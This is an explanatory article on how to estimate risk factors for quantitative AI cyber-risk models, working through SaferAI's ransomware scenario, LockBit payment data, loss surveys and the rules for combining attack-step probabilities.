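# Top-down and bottom-up estimation of risk factors in quantitative AI risk models

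## What risk factors are and two ways to estimate them

A quantitative risk model calculates how much harm a danger will cause over some period, usually a year. Its inputs, called risk factors, are quantities such as the number of people who attempt an attack, how often each person tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which analysts split a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities into one figure. Researchers now build similar models of the harm that people could do with advanced AI, and have tested them mainly on cybercrime.

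Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the inputs. To predict how much damage ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) will do next year, a modeller needs to know how many attacks a typical ransomware group attempts in a year, but nobody publishes that number. The modeller can estimate this factor top-down, by working back from a recorded total such as the year's victims, or bottom-up, by working up from smaller quantities such as the days of work that one attack takes.

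### The risk equation

For harm that people cause on purpose, the equation has four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) begins with three terms that are common in risk analysis: how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm at the end. It then splits the first term into actors, meaning the people or groups who carry out attacks, and attempts, because AI could change the two for different reasons. Newcomers may take up a crime that has become easier or more profitable, while the people already committing it may work faster. A single figure for attacks per year would not show which of these had happened.

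A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the equation to one kind of ransomware group. It estimates that there are 10 such groups, that each makes 200 attempts a year, that each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and that each success causes about $0.8 million in harm. On these estimates, the groups make 2,000 attempts a year, 128 of which succeed, and victims lose roughly $102 million.

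Because the factors are multiplied together, a proportional error in any one of them produces the same proportional error in the result. If the estimated number of groups is double the true number, the estimate of expected harm doubles too. If three factors are each double their true values, the estimate is eight times too high.

Multiplying the factors' average values gives the average harm only if the factors vary independently of one another. If criminals switch to whatever kind of attack is working, the number of actors and the probability of success rise together, and multiplying their averages gives too low a figure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that they leave this link out. The $102 million figure is even rougher because it multiplies most likely values instead of averages. Their estimate for the number of groups ranges from 1 to 40, with a most likely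 value of 10, so the average must be above 10. For their main results, they use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random values for each uncertain factor, multiplying each set of draws, and reporting the spread of the results.

The factors also have to use the same definitions. In the ransomware example, an attempt begins when the group tries to break into a particular firm, so scanning the internet for vulnerable firms does not count. A modeller could count scans instead, and the equation would still work if the probability of success were the lower probability that a scan leads to a successful break-in. Multiplying the number of scans by the success rate of break-ins would greatly overstate the harm.

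### The SaferAI cyber study

The ransomware example is one of nine scenarios in the study, which SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published in December 2025. Murray and colleagues defined each scenario by a type of attacker, a type of target and a method, and graded the attackers on a five-step scale from amateurs to the most capable state operations. The scenarios range from phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving something away) by amateurs to espionage by a state. Ransomware and infrastructure sabotage each appear twice, once against small targets and once against large ones, to test whether AI lets attackers move up to better-defended victims.

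The nine scenarios were chosen with a preference for attacks that have been common in the past, and only where AI was expected to make a noticeable difference. They are therefore not a representative sample of cybercrime, and adding up their costs would not give its total cost.

Every scenario has the same four factors and comes in two versions. In the baseline version, attackers get no significant help from AI. Its values come from public statistics, case studies and the team's judgement, and an outside expert reviewed each model. In the uplifted version, attackers have unrestricted use of either the best AI systems of autumn 2025 or a hypothetical system that can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. The test results serve as key risk indicators, which are measurements that give indirect evidence about a risk factor.

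Someone still has to judge what a test score implies for a risk factor such as the number of attackers. For the scenario of ransomware against small firms, nine of the 43 security experts approached made these estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer in the role of five different specialists. Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but for most of those seven the estimates came from simulated experts.

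The small-firm scenario, the only one whose workings were published in full, concerns a group of about ten people with resources of around $1 million. They use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal organisation, which takes a share of the proceeds, and they target firms with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group locks the firm's files and also steals copies, so that it can threaten to publish them. An assumed 30% of victims pay a ransom, at an average of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery, including lost business, costs another $650,000 and so makes up most of the harm in this model.

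Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They offer the totals as illustrations and think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as finding which step of an attack AI helps most. The workings are more useful than the totals for learning how to estimate a risk factor, because they show where each number came from and what Murray and colleagues did when they could not find one.

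Regulators and developers still want such numbers. Developers' safety policies mostly set limits on what an AI system can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its output, which is a likelihood and an amount of harm. According to CSET's summary, the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act, commits developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define them.

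### Why so few factors have a measured value

Estimates are needed because nobody has counted the attempts, and Murray and colleagues give several reasons why. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. A ransomware gang may list its victims online, but it has no reason to list the firms it failed to break into, and it keeps its size, costs and number of campaigns secret. Victims often stay silent to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they noticed.

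Where figures do exist, they often measure different things under the same name. One source that the authors consulted counts 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. The authors estimate that about 3,000 people carry out such attacks, so each would have made some 160,000 attempts that year, with only a handful of successes. They suspect that the total includes every phishing email, or even every scan. The figure is therefore useless for a model that defines an attempt as trying to break into one particular firm.

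The share of victims who pay is also hard to estimate. Chainalysis and Coveware, two firms that track ransom payments, put it at around 30%. In a survey by the security company Sophos, 56% of victims had paid and recovered their data, so the total share who paid was presumably higher. One possible explanation is that Sophos asked each company about its worst incident, which would be more serious than the average attack. Both figures may be correct, but a modeller who picks one without checking what it measures can be off by a factor of two.

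Data also go out of date. Sophos reported that the average ransom payment halved in a year, from $2 million to $1 million. Data more than a year old may therefore no longer reflect the criminal market, yet there are so few records that modellers often have to pool several years. Reports of incidents involving AI are even scarcer. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues judge them too few for robust quantitative analysis, and add that old incidents may be a poor guide to how new AI systems behave.

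Surveys and payment records give at least a rough value for the harm per successful attack, but there is very little data on the number of attempts or on the chance that an attacker of a given skill gets past a given defence.

### Direct, top-down and bottom-up estimates

A direct estimate is a value for a quantity that someone has measured or judged as a whole, without calculating it from other quantities. The recovery cost in the small-firm scenario is an example. Sophos asked companies how much it had cost them to recover from their most significant ransomware attack. The average for firms with 100 to 250 employees was $638,000, which Murray and colleagues rounded to $650,000. An expert who uses experience, without any arithmetic, to put the chance of some step at 60% also gives a direct estimate. Direct estimates can be inaccurate. The survey answers, for example, may well be too high,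 since they concern each firm's most significant attack.

A top-down estimate starts with an aggregate outcome, a recorded total that several factors produced together, and either divides out the other factors or takes a share of the total. For example, the number of attempts equals the number of successes divided by the probability of success. If records suggest that each member of a group carries out 3.5 successful attacks a year, and one attempt in ten succeeds, then each member makes 3.5 ÷ 0.1 = 35 attempts a year. The result depends on the success rate, which has to come from another source. If the true rate were 5%, the same number of successes would imply 70 attempts.

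A bottom-up estimate calculates the factor from estimates of its components. Suppose an average attempt takes about five days of one person's work, and six members of the group work on attacks while the rest look after tools and infrastructure. In a five-day week, those six do 30 days of work, enough for six attempts. This calculation needs no record of successes. Its weakness is that the modeller may leave something out, such as the days members spend waiting for one another.

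Top-down and bottom-up describe the direction of a calculation, and one model can use both. The small-firm scenario uses a top-down estimate for the number of groups, taking successive shares of a larger population of ransomware criminals. It uses a bottom-up estimate for the probability of success, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack. The larger population was itself estimated bottom-up, by adding guesses about individual gangs, so a single factor can involve calculations in both directions.

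### Fault trees, event trees and the choice of scenarios

Risk analysts also use "top-down" and "bottom-up" in a different sense, to describe the order in which they diagram a scenario. A fault tree, which is top-down, starts from the outcome the analyst wants to avoid, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree, which is bottom-up, starts from a first event, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through the points at which each safety system either holds or fails.

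Analysts draw a fault tree from the top down but usually calculate its probabilities from the bottom up, so the tree produces a bottom-up estimate. For example, a tree might have "the attack succeeds" at the top and two steps beneath it, with probabilities of 60% and 50%, the second of which assumes that the first has succeeded. If the attacker needs both steps, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If either step is enough and the two are independent, the analyst uses an OR gate and subtracts the chance that both fail from one: 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. Murray and colleagues break down the probability of success in this way and liken the process to fault tree analysis. An event tree can also combine the two approaches, because it can begin with a frequency derived top-down from accident records.

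The methodology paper also uses "top-down" in a third sense, to describe choosing scenarios by starting from a map of all the risks in a domain and narrowing it. Its example lists of attackers, targets and methods yield 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail, so the modeller discards the implausible ones and keeps a representative few. These scenarios determine which risk factors need a value, and the modeller can then estimate each factor top-down or bottom-up.

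## Deriving a factor from recorded totals

A modeller who derives a risk factor top-down, from a recorded total, goes through four steps:

1. Choose a total that the factor helped to produce. The fewer other factors the modeller has to remove from it, the better, because each one brings its own error.
2. Match the definitions. The total and the factor have to cover the same kind of event, the same victims, the same places and the same years.
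3. Correct for under-reporting, by dividing the total by the share of cases that reach the record.
4. Divide out the other factors or, if the factor is one part of the total, take successive shares until only that part is left.

For a division, the last two steps come to:

factor = recorded total ÷ (share of cases recorded × the other factors)

Suppose the police know of 300 successful attacks a year, victims report half of successful attacks, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The number of attempts is then 300 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 6,000. A modeller who forgot about the unreported attacks would get 3,000. Most of the error comes from the second and third steps, where the modeller determines what the total includes and how much is missing from it.

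### Ransom payments to LockBit

In 2022 LockBit was the most active ransomware gang in the world. It supplied software to outside crews, known as affiliates, who carried out the attacks and split the proceeds with it. *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, reports about 1,700 LockBit attacks and about $91 million in ransoms in the United States from January 2020 to the spring of 2023. Dividing the ransom total by the number of attacks gives roughly $53,500 per attack.

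The $53,500 is an average over all victims, including those who paid nothing. To find the average ransom, the modeller has to divide the total by the number of victims who paid. If 30% paid, as SaferAI assumed, then 510 victims paid an average of about $178,000 each. A risk model can use either figure, but the $178,000 has to be multiplied by the 30% who pay, which gives $53,500 again. A modeller who mistook $53,500 for the size of a ransom and multiplied it by 30% would get $16,000, having allowed for the non-payers twice.

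The 30% payment rate is also doubtful because it describes the wrong years. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives yearly payment rates from Chainalysis of 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 28.8% in 2025. If 75% of LockBit's American victims paid, the average ransom was about $71,000, less than half the earlier estimate. The figure of $53,500 per attack does not depend on the payment rate, so it is the safer number for a model that needs only the average cost per attack.

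Under-reporting does not change this ratio if the FBI, which supplied the count of attacks, missed the same proportion of attacks and payments. The ratio would be too high if victims who restored their files from backups and paid nothing were the least likely to report the attack. For example, if the record included every payment but only half of the attacks, the true average would be half the recorded one, or about $27,000 per attack.

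Neither the average per attack nor the average ransom includes the cost of recovery, which makes up most of the harm in SaferAI's small-firm scenario. Replacing that scenario's $165,000 for ransoms with the LockBit figure of $53,500 cuts the ransom part by two-thirds but lowers the harm per attack by only 14%, so a modeller with limited time would do better to check the recovery cost.

LockBit's own list of victims is a worse starting point. By the end of March 2023, the agencies behind the advisory had seen 1,653 alleged victims worldwide on the websites where LockBit published stolen data, fewer than the FBI counted in the United States alone. According to CISA, this is because LockBit named only victims who refused to pay the first ransom. Dividing the count by the share of victims who refused corrects for this. If 30% of victims paid, the total is about 2,400, but if 75% paid, it is about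 6,600.

The list has errors in the other direction too. France's cybersecurity agency handled 80 alerts linked to LockBit. In about 13% of them, it could neither confirm nor rule out a break-in because the alert was based on the gang's claim. LockBit also published some data months after the attack, so the dates on its sites are a poor guide to how many attacks happened in a given year.

### Successive shares and the number of ransomware groups

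Nobody publishes a total that a modeller could divide to get the number of groups in the small-firm scenario, so Murray and colleagues started with a larger population and took shares of it. They assumed that the three largest ransomware gangs have 150 affiliates each, since LockBit had 193 at its peak, and that five smaller gangs have 50 each. They then narrowed this total of 700 affiliates in four steps.

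| Condition | Share kept | Affiliates left | Basis for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a group of about ten people | one third | 200 | Assumption |
| Attacks firms of the chosen size | 40% | 80 | Victims by company size |
| Locks files and steals copies | 40% | 32 | One of several conflicting figures |
| Gets in through a software flaw | 29% | about 10 | Causes of recorded incidents |

A third of 700 is 233, which was rounded down to 200. Without rounding, the answer is 10.8, so the rounding makes little difference.

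The choice of evidence matters more. Murray and colleagues needed the share of groups that both lock files and steal copies. They found sources giving 30% and about 41%, and others reporting data theft in 83%, 93% and 96% of cases. Some of the higher figures may include thefts in which nobody locked any files. Murray and colleagues chose 40% as the most directly usable. A share of 90% would have left 21 groups instead of 10.

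Each share should also apply only to the cases that remain after the earlier steps. The third step concerns what share of the ten-person groups attacking mid-sized firms use both kinds of extortion, but the available figure of 40% covers ransomware attacks in general. If larger groups are more likely to steal data as well as lock files, 40% is too low here. The chain should be N × P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and so on, but published statistics usually supply only P(A), P(B) and P(C).

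In the last step, Murray and colleagues also use the 29%, which is a share of incidents, as a share of groups. That works if each group always gets in the same way. If every group uses software flaws in 29% of its attacks and other routes in the rest, all 32 groups belong in the scenario, each making fewer attempts of this kind. The product of actors and attempts could be the same, but only if the modeller lowers the attempts per group. Otherwise, the model either leaves out attacks or counts some that belong to a different scenario.

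Finally, the starting figure of 700 is uncertain. Murray and colleagues put the number of ransomware gangs at about 80 but counted the affiliates of only eight. The others are presumably small, but together they could add substantially to the total. The figure could also be too high, because a crew that works for two gangs would be counted twice.

### Why low shares multiplied together do not give a low percentile

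To get a range for the number of groups, Murray and colleagues repeated the multiplication with low shares and then with high ones, keeping the route of entry at 32% both times. Low shares of 10%, 25% and 20% for size, target and type of extortion leave about one group, while high shares of 50%, 50% and 70% leave about 40. They present 1 and 40 as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would mean the true number has a 5% chance of being below 1 and a 5% chance of being above 40.

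However, the product of several 5th percentiles is generally not the 5th percentile of the product. Suppose each low share is a 5th percentile, each high share is a 95th, and the three errors are independent. The chance that all three shares are below their low values is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. Usually one share will be too high while another is too low, so the errors will partly cancel. Under these assumptions the range is roughly 2 to 22.

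A modeller can work this out by hand, treating the errors as ratios. The high shares are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.75 times the central ones, and the natural logarithms of these factors are 0.41, 0.22 and 0.56. Squaring the logarithms, adding the squares and taking the square root gives 0.73, the logarithm of about 2.1. Multiplying the central estimate of 10.8 by 2.1 gives a high end of about 22. On the low side, the central shares are 3.3, 1.6 and 2 times the low ones. These factors combine in the same way to 4.3, and dividing 10.8 by 4.3 gives a low end of 2.5. Monte Carlo simulation is better than this method, which is approximate, and the ends of the range shift a little with the assumed shape of each distribution.

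The range of 1 to 40 would be about right if the three errors always moved together, so that whenever one share was too low the others were too. Some connection is plausible, since several of the shares rely on reports from the same security companies. The range may also be about right because the count of 700 affiliates, which it treats as certain, is itself uncertain. If that count could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the same calculation gives roughly 2 to 40. But in that case the modeller should assign the uncertainty to the affiliate count, because someone trying to improve the estimate would otherwise study extortion methods when the count is the larger problem.

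### Totals that count something else

Dividing a total by the number of people who must have produced it can quickly reveal a mismatch in definitions. The 493 million ransomware "attempts" reported for 2022 work out to more than 160,000 per attacker. Murray and colleagues estimate that each attacker carries out three or four successful attacks a year, so roughly one attempt in 47,000 would have succeeded, compared with about one in ten in their model. Misreporting can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the total must be a count of a different kind of event.

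Automated counts are prone to double counting. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 study for the UK Ministry of Defence, Anderson, Barton and colleagues give the example of botnets, networks of infected computers under a criminal's control. Many estimates of botnet size counted internet addresses. A computer's address can change from day to day, so one infected machine may appear many times. When Dutch police took down the Bredolab botnet, it was claimed to include 30 million infected machines, but the evidence pointed to about 3 million.

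The figures must also cover the same place. Where Anderson and colleagues had a figure only for Britain or only for the world, they usually converted it using Britain's 5% share of world GDP. They urge caution about the resulting global figures, because a sample covering 5% of the world economy can exaggerate local peculiarities. *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, puts about half of the world's ransomware attacks in the United States, which has only about a quarter of world GDP. Scaling up LockBit's 1,700 American attacks by GDP would therefore give 6,800 worldwide, while scaling by the share of attacks would give 3,400.

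### How a few answers dominate loss surveys

Many totals for cybercrime losses come from surveys. Researchers ask a sample of people or companies what they lost, take the average and multiply it by the size of the population. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) argues that most such totals depend on a handful of answers. In a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times. One person who reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

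Two answers would have tripled the estimate of total losses in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, which reached almost 5,000 people. They would have added $37.3 billion, but the commission excluded them, one because the loss was not identity theft and the other because it did not fit the record. Even after such checks, the commission's totals varied widely, from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008.

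The problem is worse in cybercrime surveys than in, say, election polls, because few respondents are victims and victims' losses are very unequal. In the 2006 survey, only 0.8% of respondents, about 39 people, had suffered the misuse of new accounts. If their losses were as unequal as American household wealth, the two largest would make up about half of the total.

Mistakes and exaggerations do not cancel out in such a survey. Someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500, but can overstate it by any amount. Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with surveys of sexual behaviour, in which men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the true averages must be equal. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers.

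Who answers a survey also affects the result. When a crime is rare, the estimated share of victims is roughly the true share multiplied by the ratio of victims' response rate to other people's. If victims are five times as likely to respond, the crime appears about five times as common as it is. Invented answers also distort the estimate more when the crime is rare. If 1% of respondents are victims and another 1% invent losses, half of the reported losses could be false.

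Simply dropping the largest answers does not solve the problem, because some very large losses are real. ODNI records a $75 million ransom in 2024, the largest known, which equals about 8% of the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. A survey that misses the few victims with the largest losses will underestimate the total. Florêncio and Herley calculate that a random sample of 1,000 households has only a one in ten chance of including any of the richest 0.01%, who hold about 11% of American wealth.

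Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing victims' mean loss with their median loss. The mean wealth of American households is about four times the median, and at that ratio statisticians already sample the very rich separately. At higher ratios, an ordinary survey would need an impractically large sample. In one older set of complaints to the FBI, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median $575, a ratio of almost ten. Florêncio and Herley would discard any survey that reports a mean without a median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are.

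Their conclusion that such surveys deserve no faith is too sweeping for a modeller who has no other data. Their examples are mostly surveys of individuals from before 2011. A survey in which every respondent has suffered an attack avoids the problem of rarity, but exaggerated answers or a few very large losses can still distort its average. SaferAI's $650,000 recovery cost comes from an average of this kind, so it needs a wide uncertainty range.

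### What the main loss sources count

Cybercrime totals differ partly because they are based on different definitions of loss. Anderson and colleagues distinguish between criminals' earnings, victims' direct losses, indirect losses to society (for instance, when people stop trusting online banking) and spending on defence. The cost to society is the sum of the last three. These amounts can differ enormously for the same crime. The botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars to prevent spam.

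Anderson and colleagues estimated many of these items but deliberately did not add them up, because some were so much larger and rougher than others that a total would have reflected mainly the guesses. They were responding in part to a report for the British government that put the cost of cybercrime at £27 billion a year. Experts widely disbelieved the £21 billion of this that the report attributed to espionage and thefts of business secrets. Clayton (2020), a member of the team, says it got much the same result when it repeated the exercise in 2019, although *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reports that about half of all property crime had moved online by then.

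Current sources on ransomware differ in the same way. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) collects complaints that victims file online. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, collects reports from banks and other financial institutions. Chainalysis looks for payments on blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis's latest total. The Cyentia Institute's Information Risk Insights Study (IRIS) estimates the loss per incident for all kinds of cyber incidents. *Estimating Cyber Loss Magnitude*, by the Norwegian security company mnemonic, explains what IRIS covers and compares it with other studies.

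| Source | What it counts | Latest figures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints filed online by victims | 3,611 ransomware complaints, $32.3 million lost (2025) | Usually lost business, wages, equipment and outside repairs; reports made to FBI field offices |
| FinCEN | Ransom payments reported by financial institutions | 4,194 incidents, $2.1 billion (2022–2024) | Recovery costs; payments that no institution reported |
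| Chainalysis | Ransom payments traced worldwide | About $820 million (2025) | Lost productivity and repairs; payments not yet traced |
| Cyentia's IRIS | Mainly direct losses per incident, many from public records | Median of $603,000 (2015–2024); $2.9 million for 2024 alone | Most indirect and intangible losses |

The FBI's figure comes to about $9,000 per ransomware complaint and FinCEN's to about $500,000 per incident. Some victims give the FBI no loss figure, which the FBI acknowledges makes its ransomware losses artificially low. Its table shows smaller losses from ransomware than from lottery scams. FinCEN's records depend on financial institutions noticing something suspicious, and institutions are presumably most likely to notice large payments. If American victims made half of the payments that Chainalysis traced in 2025, they paid about $410 million, almost 13 times the ransomware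 losses in the FBI's table.

Agreement between sources can be misleading too. FinCEN's total for 2023 was about $1.1 billion, and ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports about the same worldwide total from Chainalysis. Both totals could be complete only if nearly every ransom in the world had appeared in a filing to the US Treasury. More likely, at least one total is too low and they match by coincidence.

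Payments are a poor measure of harm. The casino company MGM paid no ransom after a 2023 attack but estimated its damages at more than $100 million. According to The Record, an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion of damage. That is about three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced worldwide in 2025.

Estimates of the typical ransom payment can differ by a factor of nearly 80, depending on the source. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) cites a Chainalysis median of $12,738 for 2024. Verizon's 2025 report gives a median of $115,000, and Sophos gives $1 million, based on a survey that asked companies about their most serious attack. A model of attacks on mid-sized firms should probably not use the Chainalysis figure, which may include many payments by very small victims.

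IRIS comes closest to the loss estimate required by the risk equation, since it estimates the loss per incident directly. But its $603,000 figure is a median, and expected harm requires a mean. mnemonic gives $32 million as the 95th percentile of the same losses. If the losses follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a few huge values, these two figures imply a mean of about $11 million, 18 times the median. This is only a rough guide, because the real distribution has a bulge of small losses. IRIS also includes incidents at organisations far larger than the firms in the SaferAI scenario, so a modeller would have to select companies of the right size before using either number.

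Insurers' claims data cover only insured customers and only the costs that their policies cover. Insurers would seem to have the best data because they see the bills before they pay them, but the insurer Coalition notes, in a review of the research by Anderson and colleagues, that good data are lacking on the kinds of loss that cost insurers most. In 2010, Florêncio and Herley heard an executive at Chubb, another insurer, tell a conference that the industry had no data on expected losses.

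### Unlisted causes and late figures

The main advantage of starting from a total is that it includes causes nobody thought to list. The advisory on LockBit lists five ways affiliates got into victims' networks, and it warns that their methods varied widely because so many unconnected crews used the same software. The total of 1,700 attacks covers all five routes and any that investigators missed, whereas a model that added up attacks by route would leave out any route not on its list.

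For the same reason, a total does not show why it changed. In Chainalysis's figures for 2025, total payments fell by 8% from the year before, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50% and the share of victims who paid fell from about 64% to 29%. For the total to fall by only 8%, the average payment must have risen by about 36%. A model that used only the total would have missed these three large changes because they nearly cancelled out.

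Even that explanation depends on which victims the gangs claim. If other gangs behave as LockBit did and name only the victims who refuse to pay, a fall in the payment rate lengthens their lists even if the number of attacks stays the same. On those payment rates, the share of victims who refused rose from 36% to 71%, which alone would almost double the number of names. The lists grew by only half, so the true number of attacks would have fallen by about a quarter, and the average payment would have more than doubled. The total is consistent with either account, but the two would lead to very different forecasts.

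The part played by AI is just as hard to determine. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints from 2025 as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, but a complaint can get that label only if somebody noticed that AI was used.

Totals are also published late and then revised. Chainalysis first put ransom payments for 2024 at $813 million and later raised the figure to $892 million as it traced more of them. It raised its figure for 2022 by 24%. The 8% fall in 2025 comes from comparing a new, incomplete total of $820 million with the revised one for 2024. Comparing the first estimates for both years gives a rise of about 1%, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million, which would remove the fall. A modeller looking for a trend should compare estimates made equally long after the years they cover, or add the usual revision to the newest one.

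Averaging several years gives more cases but mixes different conditions. In IRIS, the median loss for 2024 is almost five times the median for the ten years to 2024. LockBit's record from 2020 to 2023 covers the gang at its height, before the police operation of February 2024. According to ODNI, reported ransomware attacks worldwide grew by 77% in 2023 and by 15% in 2024. A modeller who had assumed 77% growth again in 2024 would have overestimated that year's attacks by more than half.

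## Building a factor from its components

Few attackers or victims report failed ransomware attacks, so a modeller has no total from which to derive the probability of success. The alternative is to build the factor from smaller quantities. To do this, a modeller:

1. lists the components, such as the steps in an attack or the different routes to the same result;
2. defines each component on the assumption that the earlier ones have already succeeded;
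3. chooses the rule that joins them, which depends on whether attackers need all of the components, need any one of them, or have to pick one;
4. gets a range for each component, from records or from experts;
5. runs a Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for the result.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, has a simple example. It breaks a cyberattack scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, three probabilities and the damage per successful attack. Each probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier steps.

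Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", or aims, for their longer list of steps. They decided against mapping every route through one typical company network because one network cannot represent a whole class of victims, there is little data on particular network designs, and experts would have had to estimate far more probabilities.

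### Rules for joining components

If an attacker needs every step, the probabilities multiply:

probability = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

With an OR gate, any one route is enough and the attacker can try them all:

probability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Sometimes any route would do but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim. Murray and colleagues call this a CHOICE. The result is an average of the routes' probabilities, weighted by the share of attackers who take each route:

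probability = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + w₃ × p₃ + …

The same two probabilities, 60% and 30%, give very different answers under the three rules:

| Situation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs both | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) | 72% |
| Either is enough, but the attacker tries only one, and 70% choose the likelier route | (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.3) | 51% |

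The 72% also depends on the routes failing independently. If a firm has a good security team, both routes may fail for the same reason, and trying the second route adds less. In the extreme case, the 30% route works only at firms where the 60% route also works, and the chance of success from trying both is still 60%.

Many attacks combine the rules. Suppose an attacker first has to pass a step with a 50% chance of success and can then try two independent routes, each with a 60% chance. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84%, so the whole attack has a 42% chance. A modeller who treated the attack as two independent paths, each with a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance, would get 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%. That is too high, because an attacker who fails the first step fails on both paths. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating each shared step only once.

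### The leak term

A list of routes is rarely complete. Analysts can allow for this with a leak term, the probability that the attack succeeds in some way that the model omits. With a leak of L, the rule for alternative routes becomes:

probability = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

A 5% leak makes little difference to the total for the routes in the table, raising it from 72% to 73%. But if the two listed routes had only a 2% chance each, their total would be about 4%, and the same leak would raise it to almost 9%. The leak therefore matters most for unlikely events, where there are usually few records for estimating it.

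A chain of necessary steps can have a leak too, in case an attacker succeeds despite failing a step that the modeller thought essential. The formula is then L + (1 − L) × p₁ × p₂ × …

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have not listed every path to success, but they set the leak term to zero in both kinds of calculation to keep the models simple. If all their other inputs were right, the resulting probability could be too low but not too high. The omission also affects comparisons between attackers with and without AI, because the models would show no increase in risk from a route that AI opened up but nobody had listed.

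Past incidents can give a rough estimate of the leak. If investigators find that one successful attack in ten used none of the listed routes, the listed routes account for about nine-tenths of the true probability. For a new kind of attack, the leak has to be estimated by judgement and given a wide range.

### The probability of a successful ransomware attack

In the scenario of ransomware against small firms, attackers must complete every step to succeed. The table gives Murray and colleagues' baseline values. The last column shows the share of attempts still going after each step.

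| Step | What the attackers have to do | Most likely value | 5th–95th percentile | Attempts still going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find a vulnerable firm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Resource development | Prepare tools | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Initial access | Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
| Execution | Run their software | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
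| Discovery | Find the important systems | 85% | 70–95% | 18% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 12% |
| Collection | Gather sensitive files | 90% | 75–95% | 10% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with their software | 90% | 80–100% | 9% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% | 8% |
| Impact | Lock the victim's files | 80% | 60–90% | 6.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities of only the five hardest steps would give a much higher answer: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 = 10.9%. This mistake is easy to make because experts estimated the effect of AI only for those steps in the table. To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not ask about any probability with a baseline of 85% or more. Discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration each look almost certain to succeed, but the chance that all four do is only 59%, so leaving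 them out raises the result by about 70%.

Murray and colleagues seem to have done something similar. To derive the number of attempts from recorded successes, they assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, which gave 350 attempts per group per year. With their own success rate of 6.4%, the same successes imply about 550 attempts, more than the 500 they chose as their 95th percentile.

About 30% of victims pay, so 6.4% × 0.3 = 1.9% of attempts end in a ransom payment. Starting from the five hardest steps would give 3.3%. The payment rate applies only to the ransom, since victims have to pay for recovery whether or not they pay the ransom. Multiplying the whole $0.8 million of harm by 1.9% would wrongly leave out the recovery costs of victims who refused to pay.

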